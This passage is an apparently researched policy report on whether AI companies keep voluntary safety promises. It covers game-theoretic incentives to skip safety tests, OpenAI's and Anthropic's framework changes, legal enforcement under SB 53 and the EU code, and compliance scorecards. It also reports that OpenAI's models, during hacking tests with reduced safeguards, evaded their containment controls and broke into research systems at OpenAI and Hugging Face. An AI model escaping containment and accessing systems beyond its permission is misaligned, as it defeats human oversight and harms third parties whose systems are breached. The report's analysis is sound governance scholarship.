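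Large customers could apply similar pressure by insisting on accredited models. This would be ordinary caution if each customer decided independently, but if the authority's members organised it, they would be encouraging buyers to avoid their rivals and would probably face antitrust scrutiny.

### Whether incumbents could shut out rivals

Two days before OpenAI confirmed the plan, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but wrote that "the dispute is over who writes them, who gets to participate", The Straits Times reported.

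A standard could hurt rivals without mentioning them. Suppose the authority requires every developer to monitor its users for misuse and withdraw a model after a serious incident. Company A can do both because it runs its model on its own servers, but a developer that publishes its model's weights can't do either, because people already have copies on their own machines. The rule has a sound safety argument behind it, but it would also remove some of Company A's cheapest competition. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether Company A voted for the rule to improve safety or to weaken its competitors.

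Audits and delays are also harder on small firms. A company with several thousand staff can assign fifty of them to compliance, while a startup might have to take its best engineers off work on its next model.

Hassabis's proposal would spare most small developers, since it exempts models below the frontier, including those from startups and universities. It also gives open-source representatives seats on the board. Thomas adds that a company that can afford to train a frontier model can afford to take part. He would start with models trained using at least 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold that only a handful had passed by July. These are good replies on cost, because a firm that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on computing power can pay for an audit.

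They are less convincing on control. Thomas himself warns that incumbents would want to draw the boundary to suit themselves, because it determines who bears the costs and who votes. He would therefore put the supervisor in charge of the threshold and the rules on open models, and have it keep a register of open models tested at public expense. The planned authority would have no supervisor and would set the benchmarks that determine which models need assessing.

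Leaving Meta and many open-model developers out of the first assessments spares them the expense, but it could also exclude them while the founders write the standards. Thomas expects early participants to gain an advantage in setting lasting norms and offers this as a reason to join, but it also gives companies the founders haven't invited a reason to object. Cohere could have a further problem, because foreign companies would have to follow the rules without a vote under Thomas's design. He defends this by pointing out that foreign companies already list their shares on American exchanges under rules they didn't help write.

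For now the authority couldn't keep anyone out of the market, so it is too early to call it a cartel. The risk of a cartel would grow if Congress or federal buyers later adopted its standards unchanged, because rules three companies wrote for themselves would then bind their competitors. The founders could reduce that risk by publishing the first standards as drafts and letting open-model developers vote on them, especially the one that defines a frontier model.

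## What makes a company keep a voluntary promise

The planned standards authority, like every pledge since 2023, would start with no legal power over the companies it covers. Without that power, whether a company keeps a promise depends largely on what it would lose by keeping or breaking it. Safety work can be expensive. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI introduced monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A rival without such monitoring can use that computing power to build a better model.

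### Why each company gains by skipping a test

Suppose Company A and Company B have both promised to run a costly safety test before they release their next models. With no tests and no accidents, each would make $10 million. The test costs $2 million. If only one company skips it, that company releases first and takes $3 million in sales from the other. Each skipped test also costs both companies $3 million, because an untested model is more likely to cause an accident that puts customers off AI in general. Their profits, in millions of dollars, are:

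| | B tests | B skips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A tests** | A makes 8, B makes 8 | A makes 2, B makes 10 |
| **A skips** | A makes 10, B makes 2 | A makes 4, B makes 4 |

Suppose companies A and B have each promised to do safety testing. If B tests, A makes $8 million by testing and $10 million by skipping. If B skips, A makes $2 million by testing and $4 million by skipping. A is $2 million better off skipping whatever B does, and the same goes for B. So both skip and make $4 million each, although each would have made $8 million if both had kept their promises. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even if each company sincerely wants both to test.

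The table covers only the companies' money. If an untested model helps someone shut down a hospital's computers, most of the harm falls on the hospital and its patients, so the public has more at stake in the test than either company does.

Real companies run many tests that nobody requires. A test can catch a flaw that would be expensive to fix after release, reassure a cautious customer or persuade a worried researcher to stay. If those benefits were worth more than $2 million to the company running the test, the dilemma would disappear. Promises matter most for tests that cost the company more than they bring in, such as one that might delay a release by months.

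### How penalties, visibility and repeated dealing change the result

Now add a penalty of $3 million for any company that skips, and assume that nobody escapes it:

| | B tests | B skips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A tests** | A makes 8, B makes 8 | A makes 2, B makes 7 |
| **A skips** | A makes 7, B makes 2 | A makes 1, B makes 1 |

Whatever B does, A is now $1 million better off testing ($8 million against $7 million, or $2 million against $1 million). Any certain penalty above $2 million would have this effect, whether it is a fine, a lost contract or a higher insurance premium.

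Some companies would skip tests without being caught. If outsiders notice only half of all skipped tests, the penalty has to exceed $4 million to deter a company that weighs its chances of being caught. If they notice one in ten, it has to exceed $20 million. Publishing test results therefore helps even when the penalty stays the same. If publication raised the chance of detection from one in ten to nine in ten, a penalty of about $2.3 million would be enough.

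Companies that release models several times a year can also punish each other for skipping tests. Suppose each company tests until it catches the other skipping, then stops for good. If A skips, it gains $2 million on this release and loses $4 million on every later one. Let *d* be the chance, after each release, that the rivalry continues to another. In millions of dollars, A can expect to make 8/(1 − *d*) by always testing and 10 + 4*d*/(1 − *d*) by skipping now. Testing is better when *d* is greater than one third. If B takes two releases to notice, A collects the extra $2 million twice, and *d* has to be greater than about 0.58.

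Most companies expect to release more than one model, so the threat of a rival retaliating on later models may encourage them to keep a promise. But a company that thinks the next model will decide the race puts little weight on what happens afterward, and some people at the leading laboratories expect AI to start improving itself rapidly. Retaliation is also bad for everyone else, because the rival responds to a skipped safety test by skipping its own.

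Rivals can copy good behaviour too, as OpenAI did when it promised to match Anthropic's employee-like access for outside evaluators. ABC News reported that Sam Altman said OpenAI needn't wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. This promise was easier to match than most because offices and badges are easy to see and cost much less than a delayed model. But both Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted help from the government on slowing down.

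### OpenAI's provision for riskier rivals

A company can also make its promise depend on what its rivals do. Suppose A and B each promise to test as long as the other does, and each can see what the other is doing. This rules out the two outcomes in the table in which only one company tests. Each company then makes $8 million if both test and $4 million if neither does, so both will choose to test. But if the condition covers every rival, a third company that promised nothing can release them both from their promises by not testing.

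OpenAI added a condition about rivals to its safety framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains, "we may adjust our requirements". The full text, in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, also covers a rival that has developed such a system without releasing it. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then change the safeguards it requires in that area only if it:

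- judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim

OpenAI's reason is that a rival's unsafe system could raise risk in the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. If one chatbot already gives out a dangerous recipe, another company's refusal to do so protects fewer people. OpenAI says the third condition is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

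It might slow such a race without preventing it. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 10, with OpenAI's at 8 and a rival's at 3, the third condition would let OpenAI drop to 4. Other companies with the same provision could do the same, and the whole industry could end up just above its weakest member. The first condition should stop this, but it is easiest to meet when the situation is already bad, because once a dangerous system is widely available, each further one adds only a little risk. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether it had met the conditions.

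Max Tegmark, president of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, was among those who criticized the provision when it appeared (Fortune, 2025). Its best feature is the public acknowledgement, because a company without such a provision could loosen its safeguards and tell nobody. The Seoul commitments, which OpenAI signed, have no exception for riskier rivals, but they let each company revise its own thresholds.

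The provision may not last, because OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In the 2025 text, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached "Critical" capability, its highest danger level. When it announced the rewrite, it already had evidence that its Astra model might have reached that level. Two weeks later, OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*. The company therefore had very little time to settle new rules before it needed them.

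### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy did not make its commitments conditional on what rivals did. PC Gamer quotes the company's 2023 explanation that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its safety procedures. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed that requirement.

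The first of the three reasons Anthropic (2026) gave was that tests were less conclusive than it had hoped. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and stronger models are out before such long studies finish.

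Anthropic also said that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". According to Firstpost, Anthropic also mentioned "heightened competition" to Business Insider.

The problem in the payoff table underlies these reasons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) calls it a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet.

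This is a serious argument against a pause lasting years, during which a company could lose most of its customers and researchers. It is much weaker against a delay of a few weeks to finish a safeguard, and the old promise covered both. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in believing that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier. To its credit, it changed the policy openly. It says it rejected the option of keeping the promise on paper while defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it never had to pause.

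The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. An appendix adds promises for three situations. Two of these involve "highly capable" models, which are roughly those that could replace Anthropic's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | The promise ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
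| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | To delay until its own risk reduction is at least as good as theirs | One careless competitor is enough to cancel the promise |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Anthropic needn't delay |

OpenAI's provision starts from a strict standard that it can loosen if a rival is careless, while Anthropic starts from what it believes it can do alone and promises to do more if its rivals are careful. Anthropic's approach is less likely to lower standards, but its promises to delay apply mostly when a delay would put it at little disadvantage, because it is well ahead or its competitors are already being careful. Since April 2026 its policy has also stated that it may pause in other circumstances if it sees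 fit, which any company could always do.

The rewrite made some of Anthropic's conduct easier to see. The company promised risk reports every three to six months, with outside review of some of them. The reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish their criticisms, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them. About once a year, another outside party is to check whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. By the model's logic, a modest promise may influence a company more than a grand one if people can check only the modest one.

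thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now regard safety commitments from any laboratory as worthless. Calling them all worthless goes too far, since Anthropic says the old policy led it to build better filters against requests about biological and chemical weapons. But the critics are right about the largest promise. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy in under three years, and a promise that a company can rewrite whenever it becomes burdensome does little to change the company's incentives.

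### What happened in the chemical and nuclear industries

Other industries have made voluntary promises, some with ways to enforce them and some without. American chemical companies launched Responsible Care in the late 1980s, a few years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Their trade association required members to adopt principles and codes on matters such as pollution and emergency planning. In its early years, the program didn't require outside checks on whether members followed the codes, and the association didn't expel those that fell short.

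King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme reduced pollution. They compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic releases that factories had to report to the federal government. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and adjusted for factory size and products. They found no evidence that members improved faster after joining. Members improved more slowly than non-members, and companies that polluted more for their size and sector had been more likely to join.

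The study can't prove that the programme slowed any company down, because companies that joined may have differed from the others in ways the data didn't capture. But it shows how a pledge can attract companies with a reputation to repair and let them share the credit that better members earned. The association later required outside certification.

Members of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) face much more pressure to comply. American utilities founded it in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Teams that include experienced staff from other utilities inspect each plant about every two years. INPO grades the plants and shares the grades with the utilities' chief executives, so a manager whose plant gets a poor grade has to face his peers. The industry's insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can also shut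 a plant down.

Even this arrangement needed the regulator at times. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the utility's board, and the utility's top executives left. It is hard to say how much of the industry's better safety record since 1979 is due to INPO, because every plant belongs to it and federal regulation became stricter in the same years.

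AI companies can copy the inspections more easily than the conditions they took place in. The utilities mostly served separate regions, so an engineer could show a visiting inspector a problem without helping a competitor. An accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. AI companies share some of that risk, but they compete for the same customers. No insurer has comparable power over them, and no American agency can shut down a laboratory for failing a safety inspection.

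### Promises to customers and investors

The law can provide some of the penalty that voluntary promises lack. To enforce the federal ban on deceptive practices, the Federal Trade Commission has to show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices. A company that withdraws a promise before breaking it would face much less legal risk than one that leaves it public, so the law may encourage companies to delete promises as soon as they stop keeping them.

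The penalty for a first offence is often mild. The US Federal Trade Commission usually obtains an order telling the company to stop, and the company faces large fines if it breaks that order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking a privacy order from 2012.

States have their own consumer laws. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). According to EPIC, a privacy group that supports the suit, Florida wants the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe and from collecting children's data without parental consent. Claims about a product used by children fit consumer law well. It would be harder to show that a customer chose a chatbot because its maker had promised to set a threshold for biological weapons.

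Such a promise may matter more to investors. American securities law lets investors who lose money sue over false statements about something important to their investment. In a public offering, they don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them. Investors in Massey Energy, a coal company, sued over its safety claims after an explosion killed 29 of its miners in 2010. The company that had bought Massey later agreed to pay $265 million to settle.

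Duball notes that Anthropic warned investors in its IPO prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Such warnings help protect a company because investors can't easily complain about a risk it disclosed. Courts also tend to dismiss lawsuits over vague statements such as "safety is our priority". A specific promise is easier to enforce, so a cautious lawyer may advise against making one.

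### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, removes some of a company's choice about whether to keep its safety promises. The law took effect in January 2026, and its main requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must write a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish it and follow it. They must also report certain serious incidents to the state. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

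This means a company can break the law by ignoring its own document. But the company still writes the document and may change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The fine is also small for companies of this size. In the first payoff table, even a guaranteed $1 million penalty would leave each company better off skipping the test. A public finding that a company had broken its own safety rules might hurt it more than the fine.

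The two leading American laboratories, OpenAI and Anthropic, have put their legal commitments in documents separate from their voluntary safety frameworks. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how it meets the California law and the European code. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework includes practices "that go beyond current legal requirements". Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy.

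The division makes sense if a company wants to try ambitious safety measures without risking a fine each time one fails, but an attorney general would probably judge the company's conduct against the less ambitious document. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. That rule could also cover a false claim about the voluntary framework.

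### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, and further duties on those offering the most capable models. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Companies that don't sign it must still comply with the act.

A signatory can use the code to show that it complies, while a company that stays out has to demonstrate compliance another way and can expect more questions from the European Commission. The Commission also considers a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. Unlike any of the shared pledges, the code therefore gives a company both a practical reason to make a promise and a legal reason to keep it.

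Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act, but it still has to meet the act's requirements.

The duties for new models began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

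### The lawsuit over the Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face shows how much of this law applies when something goes wrong. OpenAI says in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it was testing its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards reduced. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. OpenAI says it had not told them to target Hugging Face.

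Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, and the law firm Gerstein Harrow sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026, the day six companies signed the White House accord. They based their case on California's computer crime law, not on a safety pledge. They allege that OpenAI "knowingly and without permission" gained access to Hugging Face's computers, took or used data and introduced a "computer contaminant", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

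LASST also relies on a newer California law that stops a developer from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". This rules out the most obvious defense, but LASST may still have to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. OpenAI can reply that it tried to contain the models. The staff warnings that executives reportedly ignored would help LASST, although knowing that security is weak isn't the same as knowing that a model will break into a particular company.

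LASST may also lack the right to bring this case. The computer crime law gives a civil claim to the owner or lessee of the affected computers or data, and Hugging Face did not sue. LASST will have to show that it qualifies or find another legal basis for its suit. If it can't, the court may never decide whether OpenAI was responsible.

LASST is asking the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI made a similar promise in the accord, which commits it to controls that stop its models from hacking. But a court order, unlike the accord, can be enforced with fines for contempt.

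The other laws would be awkward to use here. A consumer regulator would have to find a statement about testing that misled OpenAI's customers, and an investor would need to have lost money. SB 53 requires frameworks to cover risks from models a company uses internally, so California's attorney general could ask whether OpenAI followed its own framework. But the law is about catastrophes, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. In Europe, OpenAI could point out that the model was unreleased and that the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market.

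A plaintiff could still use OpenAI's pledges in court to argue that the company foresaw the dangers of its models. OpenAI promised in 2023 to test its models for cyber risks, and its framework describes what could happen if a model escaped human control. A company that had written less about these risks would have left less evidence for a plaintiff to use.

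## How well the promises have been kept

Companies have kept their safety promises unevenly. The most complete study of the 2023 White House commitments found public evidence for about half of what the sixteen companies had promised. Ten months after the deadline, eight of the twenty Seoul signatories still had not published a full safety framework. Both counts rely on what companies publish, so they may miss good work done in private and give too much credit to companies that describe their work well.

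### Scoring the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company red-teams its models internally. They answered these questions for all sixteen companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point only if they found a document showing that it had done what the question asked. Two researchers scored each of the 480 answers separately, and the whole team settled disagreements.

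The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Promise | Questions | Average score | Detail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Help users recognise AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 92% | Companies that make no such models got full marks by default |
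| Publish reports on models | 7 | 64% | All sixteen described what their models can do |
| Study risks to society | 4 | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Share information about risks | 4 | 53% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI had a channel for sharing unpublished information with the government |
| Red-team models | 3 | 35% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI covered every risk that the promise names |
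| Use AI on large problems | 3 | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 23% | Ten companies scored zero |

The reporting score doesn't show which kinds of information companies left out. Every company described its model's abilities, which also helps to market the model, but only five published safety evaluations and only five published the results of adversarial testing.

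Anthropic's score for protecting model weights shows how a public document turns into points. The researchers asked three questions:

1. Does the company keep the weights in a secure environment? Anthropic had described several measures for protecting them, including controls that need two people to act together. It earned one point.
2. Does it have a programme to detect threats from its own staff? Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy mentioned one. It earned another point.
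3. Does it limit access to people whose jobs require it? The policy discussed tools for managing access but didn't specify that they restricted access to the weights. It earned nothing.

Anthropic scored two points out of three, or 67%. It could have scored 100% by adding a sentence to its policy, even if nobody's access changed. It might also have restricted access for years without including that sentence.

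OpenAI and Microsoft also scored 67% on this promise, while Meta and Nvidia were among the companies that scored zero. (The study's abstract gives an average of 17% instead of 23%, apparently because it leaves out three points that the detailed tables award to Palantir.) Companies have a good reason to say little about how they guard their weights, because the details could help a thief. But for each of the three questions, at least one company met the standard, so some disclosure is evidently possible. The promise also fits several signatories badly because they mostly don't develop models.

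Secrecy is a much weaker excuse for the low score on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, because an unpublicized bounty won't attract many reports. Apple had extended its bug bounty to the computing system behind its AI but not to the AI itself. Salesforce counted its existing bounty as keeping the promise but didn't specify that it covered AI. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier research that found company policies can discourage outside testers, who may fear legal action for probing a system without permission.

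### The Seoul frameworks

The central Seoul promise is easier to check, because a company has either published a safety framework or it hasn't. The deadline was 10 February 2025, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. A month later, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the evaluation nonprofit METR, included frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories, though xAI's was a draft. Six companies had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. METR also didn't count IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, or Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

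In December 2025, the number of companies with published frameworks was still twelve, and the same six had not published one. The UK government had added 01.AI and MiniMax to its list only three days before the deadline, which partly excuses them for missing it but not for the ten months that followed. Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) still had no published framework in mid-2026. Mistral may have an unpublished one, since it signed the European code of practice, which requires companies to supply a framework to the EU's AI Office.

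The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter test nine days after the deadline by checking whether the original sixteen signatories had kept every part of the promise. It found that most had not, including Meta, even though Meta had published a framework.

A look inside the documents explains how that could happen. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks on nine elements:

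| Element | Frameworks that include it |
| --- | --- |
| Safeguards for released models | 12 |
| Oversight of whether the company follows the framework | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Danger thresholds based on a model's capabilities | 9 |
| Conditions for not deploying a model | 9 |
| A schedule for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
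| Efforts to bring out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 |

All twelve companies explained how they would change their frameworks, but only nine explained when they would refuse to deploy a model. Thresholds and a willingness to hold back were the core of the Seoul promise. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia set no capability thresholds, and Cohere gave no conditions for halting development or deployment. The last row matters too, because a company that tests a model half-heartedly can wrongly conclude that the model is below a threshold.

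In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the same twelve documents against 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers work for SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped write G42's framework, which came third.

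These totals look worse than they are because the researchers deliberately chose a standard that no AI company yet meets. Comparing the companies with each other is more useful, and shows that most could improve a lot by adopting provisions already in use elsewhere. A company that copied the best existing provision on each point would score 54%, three times the median. The researchers also found the companies' wording so vague that outsiders often couldn't tell what a company would do, or whether it had done what it promised.

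### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers a wider range of conduct. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sent each 35 questions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. They used 37 indicators and chose how to weight them. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then across areas, using the US scale, where an A is worth 4.0.

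| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade in winter 2025 | Safety frameworks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | F |

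These grades mostly measure safety rather than whether companies kept their promises, so a company could keep every promise and still get a poor grade. One indicator covers the Seoul commitments, and the others range from chatbots' results on safety benchmarks to companies' work for the military.

The index tracks whether companies have implemented their frameworks, which a count of published frameworks misses. It lists Anthropic's and Meta's as substantially implemented, based in Anthropic's case on the company's own survey answer. It lists those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress, more than a year after the deadline.

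The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI for weakening or dropping earlier promises to pause if a model approached a danger level. A company that deletes a demanding promise may score better on compliance with its new text than it would have with the old one. Researchers therefore need to keep the original wording and report results against both versions.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautions that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its worries. That is a reason to treat the grades as informed opinion. The institute publishes the evidence behind them, so a sceptical reader can check the facts separately from the grades.

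Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights and so leave customers to choose the safety controls. That objection is reasonable when reviewers are grading safeguards built into a product, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the safety framework it promised.

### Two disputed releases

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025. It published a short model card (its name for a system card) about three weeks later, and a fuller one later still. Google said that the model was an experimental release, that it had tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card once the model was generally available. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promises. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including Britain's AI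 Security Institute, had examined the model.

The disagreement is about what counts as a release. In 2023 Google promised a report with every significant new release, but the text doesn't define "release" or set a date for the report. Google published the card before it dropped the "preview" label in June, so the card was early by Google's own definition of a release. But the label made little practical difference, because the public could already use the model. For three weeks people used it without the information that the promise was meant to give them. That goes against the promise's purpose, even if the wording leaves Google a defence.

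The case against xAI is stronger, because the Seoul promise had a deadline. In February 2025 the company published a draft framework that fell far short of the promise because it applied only to future models. xAI could fairly say that the public had seen a draft on time, and METR included the draft in its list. The company gave itself three more months to finish the framework, missed that second deadline in May without a public explanation, and published the final version in August.

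xAI released Grok 4 in July, between the draft and final versions of its framework, and published the model card only in August. Stelling and colleagues note that the draft contained specific capability thresholds, that Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded them, and that the final version left them out. METR still counts xAI among the companies with thresholds, because the final version includes numerical ones that the company "may utilize".

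### How far to trust the scores

In Wang and colleagues' study, a zero can mean that a company did nothing, did the work without publishing it, or published it somewhere the researchers didn't look. The companies never agreed to make their efforts public, except in the promise to publish reports. The researchers acknowledge this and argue that promises made so publicly should be backed by public evidence. That is a fair standard for openness, but the 53% reflects only the public evidence the researchers found, and the companies may have kept more of their promises than it shows.

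Some points are also easy to earn. All sixteen companies got a point for joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Cohere got four points on questions about watermarking because its main models don't produce sound or images. Without those four questions, Cohere's score would fall from 43% to 35%, and Anthropic's from 80% to 77%.

The scores also depend on the scorers' judgment. The two researchers initially agreed on 76% of the answers. Two people guessing at random would agree on about half, so many points depended on the discussion that followed. Vague promises leave more room for disagreement. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, but another scorer could reasonably have refused it because encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the company from detecting some abuse.

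Different methods can reverse a ranking. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%, because Meta's framework makes firmer commitments. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers placed Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta, because they also considered its research and published tests. They also gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D- for safety frameworks, although neither has published one. The Future of Life Institute attributes those grades largely to Chinese regulation, so they are weak evidence of what the companies chose to do.

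Well-written documents can also make a company look safer than it is. OpenAI had the highest score in Wang and colleagues' study, with full marks for red-teaming, and in July 2026 it led the Safety Index on risk assessment, though with only a C+. Later that month it disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Neither study was designed to predict such an incident, but a reader who took the rankings as a measure of how well a company contains its models would have been misled. The institute admits that it has to assume official reports are truthful.

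The September 2026 accord mostly covers what happens inside companies, where scorecards are least reliable. They are most reliable on simple, dated public facts, such as whether a company published a framework by 10 February.

### Whether the pledges changed anything

Even an accurate score can't show that a company acted because of its pledge. In Wang and colleagues' study, the first seven companies to make the White House commitments averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined two months later. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other companies 41%. These gaps don't establish that early commitment or membership makes a company more careful. Both groups of signatories had made their commitments more than fifteen months before the scoring, and the researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better.

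Some of the promises covered things companies were already doing. The first seven companies agreed the text with the White House, and a company is likely to accept a promise that describes its existing practice. OpenAI had published a system card with GPT-4 four months before it promised to publish such reports. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) records that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had detailed safety frameworks before the Seoul summit. The Seoul pledge therefore can't have caused those three frameworks, although they count towards the twelve.

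The other nine frameworks came later, several of them within days of the February 2025 deadline. It is unlikely that those companies were all about to publish anyway, so the timing is the best evidence so far that a pledge changed what companies did. But it is evidence only that the pledge led companies to publish frameworks, which they can do without changing how they test their models. Later improvements are even harder to credit to the Seoul pledge, because by then companies were preparing for the European and Californian laws.

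A convincing study would need to compare companies that signed a pledge with companies that didn't, both before and after it. Suppose the share of model releases with test results published the same day rose from 30% to 60% among signatories and from 20% to 40% among other developers. Of the signatories' 30-point improvement, 20 points might have come anyway from growing public concern or better testing tools. The pledge could account for at most the remaining 10, and only if the two groups would otherwise have improved at the same pace.

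That last condition is hard to meet with so few frontier developers. Companies that refuse to sign usually differ from signers in other ways. DeepSeek and Alibaba, for example, answer to Chinese regulators. Companies that don't sign may also adopt the signers' practices, which would make a successful pledge look ineffective.

Researchers could compare practices within the same company to help judge whether the 2023 pledge changed what companies did. The pledge named tests for biological and cyber risks but not, for example, for a chatbot's effects on its users' mental health. If companies expanded the named tests much faster than the others after July 2023, the pledge would be a plausible reason. But companies may have chosen to promise tests they already planned to expand, so researchers would also need internal plans and budgets from before the signing.

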